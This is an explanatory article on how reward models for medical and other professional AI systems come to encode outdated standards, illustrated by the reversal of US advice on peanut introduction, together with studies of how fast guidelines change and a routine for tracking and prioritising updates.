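# Keeping reward models up to date when professional standards change

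## How a reward model comes to hold a professional standard

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers use these scores to train the system, called the policy, so that it becomes more likely to write answers that score well. They use reward models where no simple program can check an answer, which includes most of the advice people want from a doctor or a lawyer. In such fields, a good answer depends partly on standards that professional bodies write and occasionally revise. A reward model built under one version of a standard keeps scoring by that version until somebody updates the model. Medicine has the best records of changes to professional standards.

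*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) describes a typical training loop for a medical system. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and a scorer gives each one a number. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each number with the others in the group. It then makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse ones less so, with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting far from its starting point. The policy receives only these numbers from the scorer, so if the scorer ranks an outdated answer above a current one, training pushes the policy toward the outdated answer, even if the policy had already learned the current advice from its earlier training on text.

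### The advice on peanuts

A guideline is a document in which an issuing body advises practitioners. A recommendation is one piece of advice within it, such as when to start a treatment and for whom. Recommendations are the unit that matters for a reward model, because the issuing body can reverse one without changing the others. For example, US advice on giving peanut to infants at high risk of allergy was completely reversed, and the dates are easy to check, though not all changes are complete reversals.

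In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics published *Hypoallergenic infant formulas*. The abstract is about formula and doesn't mention peanuts, but the statement also covered solid foods. According to a table in *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction*, the Academy advised giving high-risk infants dairy products from age one, eggs from two, and peanuts, nuts and fish from three. A bracketed note in the table reads "no evidence presented".

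The Academy replaced that statement in January 2008. Its new report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease* (2008), found little evidence that delaying solid foods beyond 4 to 6 months prevents allergic disease. The side-by-side table shows that this finding covered peanut by name. The Academy therefore withdrew the advice to wait, but it did not yet tell parents to start early. For some years, the correct answer to parents who asked was roughly that there was no good reason to delay.

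The case for starting early came from the Learning Early about Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial. Its investigators had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the United Kingdom as among Israeli children of similar ancestry, who usually start eating peanut foods at about seven months. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 640 infants to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. The infants were 4 to 11 months old and had severe eczema, egg allergy or both.

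Among the 530 evaluated infants whose skin had not reacted to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut were allergic to it at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. Among the 98 with a mild skin reaction at the start, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* pools the two groups and gives rates of 17.2% and 3.2%, or one case of allergy prevented for about every seven infants fed peanut. Parents knew which group their child was in, and the trial ran at a single site. But the outcome rested mainly on supervised feeding tests, which were double-blind for any child who showed signs of a possible allergy, so parents' expectations are unlikely to have produced a gap this large. The investigators did not enroll infants who had a strong skin reaction at the start, so the results don't cover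 them.

In January 2017 an expert panel sponsored by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases turned the result into a recommendation. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) recommends that infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both start on age-appropriate peanut foods "as early as 4 to 6 months of age". It advises clinicians to strongly consider a blood or skin test first. An infant with a large skin reaction stays under a specialist's care, so the new advice did not treat all high-risk infants the same way.

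The panel rated its evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence and the strength of recommendations. Togias and colleagues define certainty by how likely further research is to change a recommendation. New studies are very unlikely to change it if the evidence is rated "high", may change it at "moderate", and are likely to change it at "low". Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high" and is rated lower if, for instance, the data are sparse or the patients unrepresentative. The panel uses "recommends" for strong recommendations and "suggests" for weak ones. Someone maintaining a reward model can read a low certainty rating as a warning that the advice may not last.

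The meaning of "high risk" also changed. According to *A systematic review of the role of hydrolyzed infant formulas*, the Academy's earlier definition counted an infant as high-risk if both parents, or a parent and a sibling, had a history of allergy. The 2008 report required only one such relative. The 2017 panel based risk on the infant's own eczema and egg allergy instead of family history. A baby with two allergic parents but no eczema or egg allergy was therefore high-risk in 2000 but not in 2017. A scoring criterion that mentions "high-risk infants" without defining them is ambiguous, whatever advice it gives.

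Current advice still favors introducing peanut early. *The Effects of Early Nutritional Interventions on the Development of Atopic Disease* (Greer, Sicherer and Burks, 2019) replaced the Academy's 2008 report, and in it the Academy accepted that early peanut may prevent peanut allergy. Guidance still differs on what should happen before the first feeding. *When to Introduce Egg, Peanut Butter & Other Common Food Allergens*, the Academy's page for parents by Cox and Pistiner, tells families of high-risk infants to talk to the pediatrician first. *Introducing Peanuts Early*, from the American College of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology (ACAAI), advises against routine testing, but also suggests talking to a doctor if the parent is worried about severe eczema. An answer that both bodies would accept today is to offer peanut in an infant-safe form from around 4 to 6 months, once the baby is managing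 other solids, and to speak to the doctor first if the baby has severe eczema or egg allergy.

### Learning from preference pairs

The older and still common way to build a reward model starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one question, with a label for which is better. The reward model assigns each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

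P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead for A gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the model's weights so the formula assigns high probability to the labels the raters gave. The usual loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability.

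Suppose that in 2001 a team collected pairs on the peanut question. Answer A was to keep peanut out of a high-risk infant's diet until age three, and answer B was to introduce it at 4 to 6 months. The raters knew the Academy's advice and chose A in 19 of 20 pairs. For two fixed answers, the best-fitting gap in score is the logarithm of the odds, ln(19/1), or about 2.9 points in A's favor. The same reward model would still score A about 2.9 points higher today. The raters were right by the standard of their day and the model fitted their choices well, so its accuracy on the original data would not reveal a problem.

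The formula has no term for the date. If the team now adds an equal number of new pairs in which raters choose B 19 times out of 20, the pooled labels are split evenly and the best-fitting gap is zero. The reward model then gives the old and new advice equal scores, which is an improvement, but the new advice should score higher. In practice, reward models also generalize from their training pairs to new answers, so outdated labels may well affect scores on other questions. A model trained on the 2001 labels could have learned, for instance, to give higher scores to advice to delay any allergenic food, not just peanuts.

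If parents followed the advice resulting from that 2.9-point error, there would be about 14 extra cases of peanut allergy per hundred infants like those in LEAP, which is roughly the difference between the trial's two arms. The comparison is inexact because the trial's avoidance group avoided peanuts until age five, while the advice from 2000 was to avoid them until age three.

### Scoring against a rubric

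A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points for each, used to score an answer. A language model acts as the judge, reading the answer and deciding which criteria it meets. Together, the judge and rubric produce a number for each answer, so in training they do the same job as a reward model learned from pairs. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, shows the scale rubrics have reached. Yang and colleagues count more than 5,000 conversations and 48,000 criteria, which physicians wrote with input from 262 doctors in 60 countries.

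Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, who train models to reason about hospital inpatients, give the score as a formula:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points), clipped to the range 0 to 1

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe behavior. Negative points count only in the numerator of the score, so they can lower the score, but an answer that avoids every fault gets no bonus.

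Here is an invented rubric that follows the 2000 advice, applied to the same two answers. Both answers also tell the parent to talk to the child's doctor.

| Criterion | Points | "Wait until three" | "Start at 4 to 6 months" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises keeping peanut out of the diet until age three | +7 | met | not met |
| Tells the parent to discuss the plan with the child's doctor | +3 | met | met |
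| Advises giving peanut in the first year | −8 | not met | met |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1 | (3 − 8)/10 = −0.5, clipped to 0 |

Today's correct answer gets the lowest possible score, the same as gibberish. Clipping makes this worse because the policy learns by comparing answers to the same question. Nagar and colleagues have the policy write four or eight answers per question. If all eight give the current advice, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. If one gives the old advice, it scores 1 and gets all the reinforcement. A policy that starts out giving the right answer could therefore look stable for a while and then slide toward the wrong one.

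### Where the guideline gets in

In the 2001 example, the standard came from the raters' knowledge. A preference label records which answer the rater preferred, but normally not which guideline the rater had in mind, if any. Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee that the labels follow the current guideline. Gupta, Bilaver and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*, surveyed 1,781 US pediatricians about the 2017 peanut advice. They found that 93% knew of it, but of those, 29% were following it in full and 64% in part. Labels from a group like that would probably mix the new advice with older habits. Training stores this mixture in the reward model's weights, where nobody can look up the peanut rule or correct it by hand. A team that kept its preference pairs can at least relabel them, but a team that bought a finished reward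 model doesn't have that option.

Some developers deliberately train a professional standard into the reward model. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical reward model built with a method called MR-RML. The method starts with a grid of quality dimensions, clinical scenarios and medical disciplines. A language model writes questions to cover the grid and a set of checkable criteria for each question. The answers vary in quality by design. A language model given authoritative guidelines writes the good ones, a general medical model writes the middling ones, and the poor ones contain planted errors such as a wrong dose. A strong judge scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion. For each dimension, the reward model trains on the best answer, the worst and one in between,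 with the Bradley-Terry loss applied to all three pairings. An extra term in the loss is meant to keep the middle answer's score between the other two.

After that point, the guidelines and the criteria are no longer used. The finished model scores an answer from the question, the answer and a short description of one quality dimension. One description covers accuracy and safety in medication and includes the phrase "complying with medical standards", but doesn't state any standard. The model turns the question and answer into one vector and the description into another, and the score is the length of the first along the direction of the second. No part of that calculation corresponds to a recommendation that a reader could find and edit. The scores reflect the version of the standard that the guidelines contained when the language model wrote the good answers.

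Jin and colleagues train a separate reward model because running a judge over a rubric for every answer during training is expensive, and they argue that a separate model is cheaper and more consistent. They also list constantly changing medical standards among the problems their method should address, but the design looks weaker on that point. A new guideline would mean generating new good answers, judging them and retraining the reward model, unless someone found a shortcut. Their policy scored 62.7 out of 100 on HealthBench, well above the model they started from, but HealthBench is itself a fixed set of criteria, so the score is little evidence of how well the method handles a change in standards.

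A standard is much easier to update when it is in a written rubric that stays in use during scoring. Anyone with access can search the criteria for "peanut", read what earns points, and change the line. A criterion can even include the dates when it applies. Keeping the criteria current is still difficult, partly because there are 48,000 of them and partly because of how they are written. Nagar and colleagues have a language model write each rubric from a real patient's hospital record, including what the care team went on to do. This has the advantage of basing the criteria on actual care instead of a model's opinion, but a criterion may also reflect the practice of the year the patient was in hospital, without any sign of this in its wording.

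Rubrics also vary in how much of the standard they contain. Yang and colleagues grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them into 29 general ones, which cost far less to develop than criteria for each conversation. General criteria go out of date slowly, but often because they omit the substance of the standard. For example, "gives accurate advice on introducing allergenic foods" is as suitable a criterion now as it was in 2000, because the judge has to supply the meaning of "accurate".

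In that case, the standard comes from the judge's pretraining. A language model trained on a broad range of text may well have learned the 2000 advice, its withdrawal and its replacement, along with years of parenting columns based on any of them. A developer can't tell from the weights which version will govern a particular verdict, and can only give the judge test answers and look at the scores. The developer also can't change that knowledge without further training. Switching to a newer judge may change the standard, for better or worse, even if the rubric stays the same, while keeping the same judge so that scores remain comparable also keeps its old knowledge.

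The last way to give a reward model a standard is to supply it as text at scoring time. The judge in CLR-voyance already works this way in part. Along with the answer and the rubric, it receives a reference answer and a list of the events in the patient's record that support it. The policy sees none of this, only the resulting score. A developer could supply the relevant passage of a guideline in the same way. The standard would then be as easy to read as a rubric and even easier to replace, because a new passage takes effect with the next answer scored and no weights have to change. This works only to the extent that the judge follows the passage when it conflicts with what the judge learned in pretraining. A judge pretrained on years of advice to wait until three might still mark down an answer that follows the 2017 recommendation, even when that recommendation is included in its input.

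## How often standards change, and in what ways

US advice on peanuts changed twice between 2000 and 2017. How much upkeep a reward model needs depends on whether that pace is typical and how often advice changes that much. Researchers have measured change in medicine in two ways. Some count the trials that contradict an existing practice, while others track how long published guidelines stay valid. Only the second method gives a rate over time, although people often quote results from the first as rates.

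### Trials that overturn a practice

A medical reversal occurs when a later, better study finds that an established practice does not work or does harm. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked for reversals in JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. Of the 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices they found, 1,373 tested something new, and in another 1,229 an established practice did well or the result was unclear. They dropped 19 of the remaining 415 because systematic reviews contradicted them, leaving 396 reversals, or 13% of the trials. Reviews confirmed 209 of these. For the others, the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had done one, so some may turn out to be wrong.

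One of the 396 concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national stroke guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, 10% of patients with stockings developed a clot, compared with 10.5% of patients without them. Adverse events affected 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without.

Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied similar methods to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 1,542 randomized trials (4%). This is lower than the previous study's 13% partly because trials of new treatments, which can't reverse anything, made up a larger share of the cancer trials. Among trials of established practices alone, the share was 13% (64 of 495) in the cancer journals and 24% (396 of 1,644) in the previous study. An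 earlier review of the New England Journal of Medicine, cited in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, covered 363 papers that re-examined established practices. In 40% of them, the practice was no better than what it had replaced. The share therefore ranges from 4% to 40%, depending on the journals and on which trials are included in the denominator.

None of these figures is a yearly risk. To calculate one, we would need a list of the practices in use at the start of a year and a count of those reversed by the end. The reviews start from published trials, and researchers choose which practices to test again. Many are never retested. According to *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*, a search covering 158 critical-care practices found attempts to reproduce the original result for only 66. A practice that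 nobody tests again can't appear among the reversals, however poor it is. The 13% therefore doesn't mean that 130 of the 1,000 recommendations in a reward model are wrong.

The reviews are more useful for estimating workload. Dividing each journal's reversals by the years covered gives about 18 a year for the New England Journal of Medicine, 10 for JAMA and 8 for the Lancet. Someone who maintains a general medical reward model could expect around 36 a year from these three journals, plus others from specialist journals. Not all of them will matter, because Haslam and colleagues counted any practice with documented use outside trials, and they note that some were never widely used.

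They also estimated how long each cancer practice had been in use before a trial reversed it. The median was at least nine years, since they counted from the earliest published evidence of use they had. An outdated practice has therefore typically had at least nine years to spread through articles, textbooks and the habits of the people who label preference pairs.

### How long a guideline stays valid

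The best-known estimate comes from Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*. They surveyed the experts who had written 17 guidelines from a US government agency, and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. They could not reach a conclusion on the last. The agency's summary, AHRQ (2002), lists the guidelines on heart failure, unstable angina and depression among the seven that it should withdraw. The three valid guidelines were two on pressure ulcers and one on cardiac rehabilitation.

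Shekelle and colleagues then used survival analysis, which estimates the share still valid at each age. About 90% of the guidelines were valid at 3.6 years (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6), and about half were outdated at 5.8 years (5.0 to 6.6). It's tempting to treat 5.8 years as a half-life, as if guidelines decayed like a radioactive element, with the same risk every year. The share still valid after t years would then be:

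S(t) = 0.5^(t / 5.8)

If the risk of expiring were constant, the estimated half-life would mean that 65% of guidelines were still valid at 3.6 years, far below the estimated 90%. The two estimates are consistent only if the risk was low at first, averaging about 3% a year up to 3.6 years, and then rose to about 23% a year. Seventeen guidelines is a small sample, and the 90% point corresponds to only about two of them having expired. But a constant risk doesn't fit even at the limits of the confidence intervals. With the longest half-life in the interval, 6.6 years, only 76% would still be valid at 2.6 years, the earliest date in the interval for the 90% point.

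The risk that a whole guideline goes out of date also seems to rise with age at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. Its guidelines had a median lifespan of 60 months. With that median, a constant risk would leave 66% of them up to date after three years, but about 86% were. The risk is probably lower at first because the panel has just read all the existing evidence, and the trials that will eventually cast doubt on its advice take years to run.

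### From guidelines to recommendations

How long individual recommendations last matters more for a reward model. For 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, the share still valid was 92.0% after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. A recommendation counted as outdated from the date of the first new study that could trigger an update.

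In this sample, the yearly risk of a recommendation becoming outdated falls from 8% in the first year to about 4% in the fourth, whereas the risk for whole guidelines rises. The decline could be chance, since only 25 recommendations became outdated, or advice in fast-moving areas may have expired first and left the more durable advice. A developer who leaves a new guideline alone for its first three years because 90% of guidelines last that long could miss a change in nearly a fifth of the recommendations.

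Suppose a reward model encodes 1,000 current recommendations. If they become outdated at the same rate as those in the Spanish sample, about 200 will be outdated after three years. Time is counted from the guideline's literature search, so a model built from guidelines whose searches are already two years old would start with about 140 outdated recommendations.

Most of those 200 would not be reversals. In the Spanish sample, new studies often changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation, but they changed the direction of only one recommendation out of 113, on drug treatment for depression, or about nine in 1,000 over roughly four years. Because this rate comes from a single case, the true rate could be several times higher or close to zero. The figure of 200 is also uncertain, because the clinical experts and the methodologist who judged the new studies agreed poorly on which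 ones were important enough to trigger an update.

A new study can undermine a recommendation years before the issuing body rewrites it. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) examined nine NICE guidelines and found a median of 7.2 years between the original version and the update. A developer therefore has to decide whether the reward model should follow the latest evidence or the issuing body's current text. If it should follow the text, many of the 200 would still be correct after three years, even though the evidence had changed.

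Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) measured changes in the official text. They took 619 top-class recommendations from 11 US cardiology guidelines, "top class" meaning that doctors should give the treatment or perform the procedure, and looked for each one in the guideline's next version. The new versions kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). The loss of about one in five matches the Spanish figure only by coincidence, because this loss is per revision and the Spanish one is per three years. Losses also varied widely between guidelines. One kept 94.1% of its top-class recommendations and another kept 15.4%, so a developer who assumed a 20% loss everywhere would badly underestimate the work on the second.

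Standards can change much faster in living guidelines, whose individual recommendations the issuing body reviews continually and updates when new evidence warrants it. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. Median survival was 739 days overall, 335 days for recommendations about drugs, and 775 days for those about other kinds of treatment.

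These figures measure the time until NICE updated or withdrew a recommendation, which is not always the time until the advice changed. McFarlane and colleagues counted corrected links and clearer wording as minor updates. Even a major update could leave the wording unchanged if NICE reviewed new evidence and reached the same conclusion. The researchers also counted a recommendation as ended if NICE merged its guideline into another.

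Half of the recommendations were still in force at 739 days, but only a quarter at 781. If the risk had stayed constant, that second halving would have taken another two years instead of six weeks. NICE probably withdrew or merged whole guidelines at once, which would fit the researchers' remark that withdrawals were common among recommendations on how to organize services. If changes arrive in batches like this, a monthly average would be a poor basis for planning. COVID-19 was also an extreme case, a new disease with no prior evidence and many trials, so its drug advice is better treated as an example of how fast standards can change than as typical.

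### Which advice changes first

In the cardiology data, recommendations with weaker evidence were more likely to change, so a developer could check those more often. Neuman and colleagues found that the new guideline versions kept 90.5% of recommendations backed by multiple randomized studies, 81.0% of those backed by one trial or by observational data, and 73.7% of those backed by opinion. After adjustment for differences between guidelines, the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted were about three times as high for recommendations backed by opinion as for those backed by multiple randomized studies.

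In the COVID-19 data, by contrast, recommendations based on quantitative evidence had a shorter median survival (321 days) than those based on the committee's consensus (739 days). Part of the gap arises because much of the consensus advice concerned the organization of services, where few trials were under way. But among recommendations on treatments alone, the medians were still 205 and 354 days. When new trials arrive every week, the next one is most likely to change advice that is itself based on trials. In the Spanish sample, the number of new studies on a recommendation's topic predicted whether it needed updating, but the recommendation's strength did not.

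A low certainty rating is therefore a useful warning in a settled field like cardiology, but a poor guide in a field where research is moving quickly. New research on a topic is not a reliable sign that advice will change either, because most of it confirms the existing advice. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* (Turner, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 44 topics in Australia's living stroke guidelines. Since 2017 the guideline team had added new studies to 40 of them, but it had changed its recommendations on only eight and was revising six more. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim, 2006) describes a similar exercise with 20 cancer guidelines. A year of searching found 80 pieces of new evidence, 19 of which contributed to changes in six guidelines. A developer who retrained a reward model whenever a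 relevant study appeared would usually be retraining it on the same advice.

### What each kind of change requires

The counts so far group together changes that need different corrections. The table sorts the changes by how the scores need to be adjusted.

| Change | Example | Correction to the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | "Keep peanut from high-risk infants until three" becomes "start at 4 to 6 months" | The answer that used to score lower must now score higher |
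| Weaker or stronger wording | A treatment that doctors "should" give becomes one they "may consider" | The same advice still earns credit, but an answer that is too firm loses some |
| Changed threshold or population | The test for "high risk" moves from family history to the infant's own eczema or egg allergy | Scores change only for people whom the old and new definitions classify differently |
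| New option | A second drug becomes an acceptable alternative to the first | Answers that offer the second drug earn credit, and answers that offer the first keep theirs |
| Withdrawal without replacement | In 2008 the American Academy of Pediatrics drops its advice to delay peanut, without advising an early start | The old advice loses its advantage, but its opposite does not gain one |

A reversal is the most harmful change to miss and probably the easiest to describe. In the earlier example with preference pairs, the old advice scores 2.9 points higher than the new advice, and after the reversal the new advice should have that lead instead.

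Withdrawn advice is harder to represent. A reward model reflecting the 2008 standard should score "wait" and "don't wait" about equally. Deleting the old preference pairs doesn't guarantee this, because pairs about other foods may also have trained the model to favor delay. Similarly, if a team removes the rubric criterion that rewards waiting but forgets the one that penalizes introducing peanut early, scores based on the rubric will still favor waiting.

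Withdrawals are also common. In the cardiology guidelines, omissions outnumbered downgrades and reversals combined. An omission doesn't show that the advice was wrong. A panel may omit a recommendation because it has become too obvious to state or because it belongs in another guideline. A developer may have to find the reason before deciding whether to keep rewarding the old advice. Anyone searching for withdrawn standards would also need to try several terms. For HIQA's *Retiring a clinical guideline* (2025), a brief from Ireland's health-quality regulator, researchers looked for handbooks on the subject using "sunsetting", "withdrawing", "inactivating" and "rescinding" as synonyms for "retiring".

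A changed threshold leaves most of the old judgments correct. In 2017, US cardiology bodies lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. Preference pairs about a patient at 150/95 or 115/75 are as good as they were before. Only pairs about patients between the old and new thresholds are affected. If those pairs make up 5% of a test set, a reward model that gets all of them wrong can still score 95%.

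When a revised standard only weakens or strengthens a recommendation, two answers may recommend the same treatment and differ only in how firmly they do so. A judge that checks only whether an answer mentions the treatment will miss the difference. Old preference pairs may also contain little information about it, because raters had no reason to compare a firm answer with a tentative one while everyone agreed on the advice.

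New options don't appear in the lifespan studies at all, because those studies follow old recommendations forward. They make up a large part of guideline updates all the same. Martínez García and colleagues tracked what happened to the 1,106 recommendations in the original versions of their nine NICE guidelines:

| What NICE did | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Left in place without reviewing the evidence | 783 |
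| Made a small amendment without reviewing the evidence | 94 |
| Reviewed the evidence and kept the recommendation | 27 |
| Reviewed the evidence and replaced the recommendation | 78 |
| Deleted the recommendation | 124 |

NICE also added 294 recommendations, which made up 22% of the updated guidelines. Some introduced new options, and others dealt with questions the old versions hadn't covered. A developer who corrected every outdated judgment in a reward model could still miss all of these additions.

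NICE left 783 recommendations in place without reconfirming them, so a new publication date on the guideline doesn't mean they were checked again. Of the 229 recommendations it reviewed or deleted, NICE kept only 27 unchanged. The other 783 were not necessarily mostly out of date, because NICE presumably chose to review the areas where it expected changes.

A change in the text may also require no correction. NICE gave reasons for only 81 of the 296 recommendations it amended, replaced or deleted. Among those with a stated reason, 23 of the 35 amendments and 11 of the 33 replacements were improvements in writing style. An automatic comparison of the two versions would flag all of these, and someone would have to read them to learn that the advice was the same.

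One sentence can also change in two ways at once. In 2004 NICE advised doctors to inform women having a common form of IVF that taking either of two hormones, human chorionic gonadotrophin or progesterone, afterward improves pregnancy rates. In 2013 it instead told doctors to offer progesterone, because new evidence showed that only progesterone was useful. The revision strengthened the wording from informing to offering, and it dropped human chorionic gonadotrophin. Old preference pairs that favor an answer recommending progesterone are still correct, but pairs that favor an answer recommending human chorionic gonadotrophin now train the reward model to prefer outdated advice.

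### When the old rule still applies

In all these cases the new advice replaces the old for anyone who asks today. But people also ask about past events, and the old rule may still apply to those. If a parent asks whether a pediatrician was careless in 2004 to advise against peanut before age three, a good answer would explain that this was the Academy's advice at the time for infants at high risk. A reward model that has learned to penalize every mention of waiting until three would give that answer a lower score.

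In law, whether a new rule applies can depend on when a case ended. In 1972, in *Apodaca v. Oregon*, the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous jury. It overruled *Apodaca* in 2020, in *Ramos v. Louisiana*. A year later, in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, it held that prisoners whose convictions were already final could not use the new rule to challenge them in federal court. So a Louisiana prisoner who was convicted on a 10–2 vote and lost a final appeal in 2015 can't have the conviction overturned in federal court on that ground. A reward model that had learned only that the Court overruled *Apodaca* might favor an answer that gives this prisoner false hope. The state matters too, because Oregon's supreme court decided in 2022 to apply the new rule to old convictions there.

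Accounting standards usually state when they take effect. IFRS 16, the international standard on leases, came out in January 2016 and became compulsory for financial years starting on or after January 1, 2019. It requires companies to put most of the leases they hold on their balance sheets, whereas the previous standard, IAS 17, kept many of them off. A company that did not adopt IFRS 16 early could correctly leave an ordinary office lease off its 2018 balance sheet, but doing the same in 2019 would generally be an error. Companies could also choose not to restate the 2018 figures shown beside the 2019 ones, so a single page of a report can follow both standards.

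To score such answers correctly, a reward model needs the date of the event as well as the date of the question. For IFRS 16 it also needs the date the standard took effect, because most companies could still correctly follow the old rule for three years after the new one was published.

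## Noticing a change and deciding whether it matters

Before a developer can record when a standard took effect, somebody has to notice that it changed. Groups that run living guidelines have a similar problem, and a reward model's maintainer can borrow most of their routine. The main difference is that a guideline panel watches for studies that might change its advice, while the maintainer mostly watches for changes in the advice itself, which are fewer and usually quicker to read.

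### A register of recommendations

El Mikati, Khabsa and colleagues (2022) set out the routine in *A Framework for the Development of Living Practice Guidelines in Health Care*, with the help of 51 people who had experience with guidelines. Their central rule is to update each recommendation separately. The framework gives little practical detail, but *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) from the Australian Living Evidence Consortium gives more, drawn from living guidelines on stroke, diabetes, COVID-19 and other conditions.

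To follow the same rule, a reward model's maintainer needs a register with one entry per recommendation, linked to every preference pair and rubric criterion that rests on it. Without those links, a developer who hears that the peanut advice has changed has to search the whole training set, and a search for "peanut" would miss a pair about nut butter or "allergenic foods". An entry might look like this, with invented counts and names of roles:

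| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation | Start peanut foods as early as 4 to 6 months; strongly consider testing first |
| Applies to | US infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both |
| Source | Expert panel addendum, January 2017; dated copy on file |
| Earlier advice | Wait until age three (2000, withdrawn 2008) |
| Preference pairs | 212 on peanut, 37 on other allergenic foods |
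| Rubric criteria | 9 |
| Next check | First week of next quarter |
| Who decides | Pediatric lead; deputy, allergy lead |
| Last decision | Checked, no change, with date and reason |

Linking preference pairs to guideline recommendations takes the most work, because preference labels rarely name a guideline. A language model could propose links for a professional to check. A team that bought a finished reward model has no pairs to link, but it can link each recommendation to a few test questions.

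### Choosing what to watch, and how often

The consortium advises keeping a question under continual watch only if it matters for decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely to appear. Folic acid in pregnancy is an important question, but it does not qualify because the evidence is already so strong that another trial would be unlikely to change the advice. A maintainer can apply the same three criteria, judging importance partly by how often users ask the question.

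As a working standard, the consortium suggests searching for new studies every three months and publishing any updated recommendations every six. Actual schedules vary widely. At the peak of the pandemic, Australia's COVID-19 team searched daily and its panels met weekly. The stroke team searched monthly. It consulted its panels every two or three months at first, then every six months unless a critical study appeared.

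NICE's *COVID-19 technology appraisal recommendations* (2023) describes a similarly close watch on COVID-19 medicines. Each week, staff searched for new trials and for laboratory studies of whether antibody drugs still worked against new variants. They also read the government's monthly briefings on variants and continually followed important ongoing trials.

NICE (2025) sets no standard review interval for its guidance as a whole. When it publishes guidance, it decides how closely to monitor each recommendation or group of recommendations. At a minimum, it considers drug safety alerts and any evidence that people send in. If an ongoing trial could settle an open question, NICE can schedule a review for when the results are due. *Updating*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), advises giving every recommendation its own review date. It suggests 5 to 10 years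 for stable advice, 3 to 5 years for moderately active topics, and no more than a year where research is moving fast.

Panels need long intervals partly because they must read and appraise the new studies. A maintainer who only has to see whether a document has changed can check more often. Weekly checks of safety alerts and fast-moving living guidelines, with quarterly checks of the rest, seem manageable, but checking everything weekly would be wasteful. Earlier interim rules from NICE let the gap between searches grow from 3 months to 12 when few relevant studies appeared, and ended the searches after a year of finding little. A maintainer could also lengthen the gap for quiet topics, but should not stop checking, since a panel may revise a guideline after many quiet years.

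### Triggers and triage

Most new studies don't justify reopening a recommendation. The consortium tells panels to agree in advance on criteria for reopening one, because a panel that decides case by case may favor studies whose results it likes. A panel might wait for a minimum number of participants, or for an effect large enough to matter, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. It could instead wait for data that would change the GRADE certainty rating or move the confidence interval across the threshold for recommending the treatment. Studies that don't meet the criteria go into a backlog, and the panel needs to set a date for reviewing it.

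The usual triggers for reviewing a reward model would be a new edition of a standard, a recommendation that disappears from the text, a safety alert or, in law, a court ruling. A large trial that contradicts a recommendation should also prompt a review, even if the issuing body hasn't acted. At this stage a person examines the change, and the model's scoring stays the same for now.

When several changes arrive together, the maintainer needs a rule for which to handle first. NHMRC suggests rating recommendations as high, medium or low priority, partly by how much a change would affect patients and the health system. A developer with usage data can make a more explicit estimate:

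priority = questions per month × share of answers the change makes wrong × harm per wrong answer

In this invented example, the harm weights are 1 for inconvenience or wasted money, 10 for harm a doctor can treat, and 100 for death or permanent injury.

| Change | Questions per month | Share made wrong | Harm weight | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator warns that a drug can harm a fetus | 40 | 100% | 100 | 4,000 |
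| Threshold for high blood pressure falls | 5,000 | 5% | 10 | 2,500 |
| Advice on a supplement weakens from "take" to "may consider" | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 500 |

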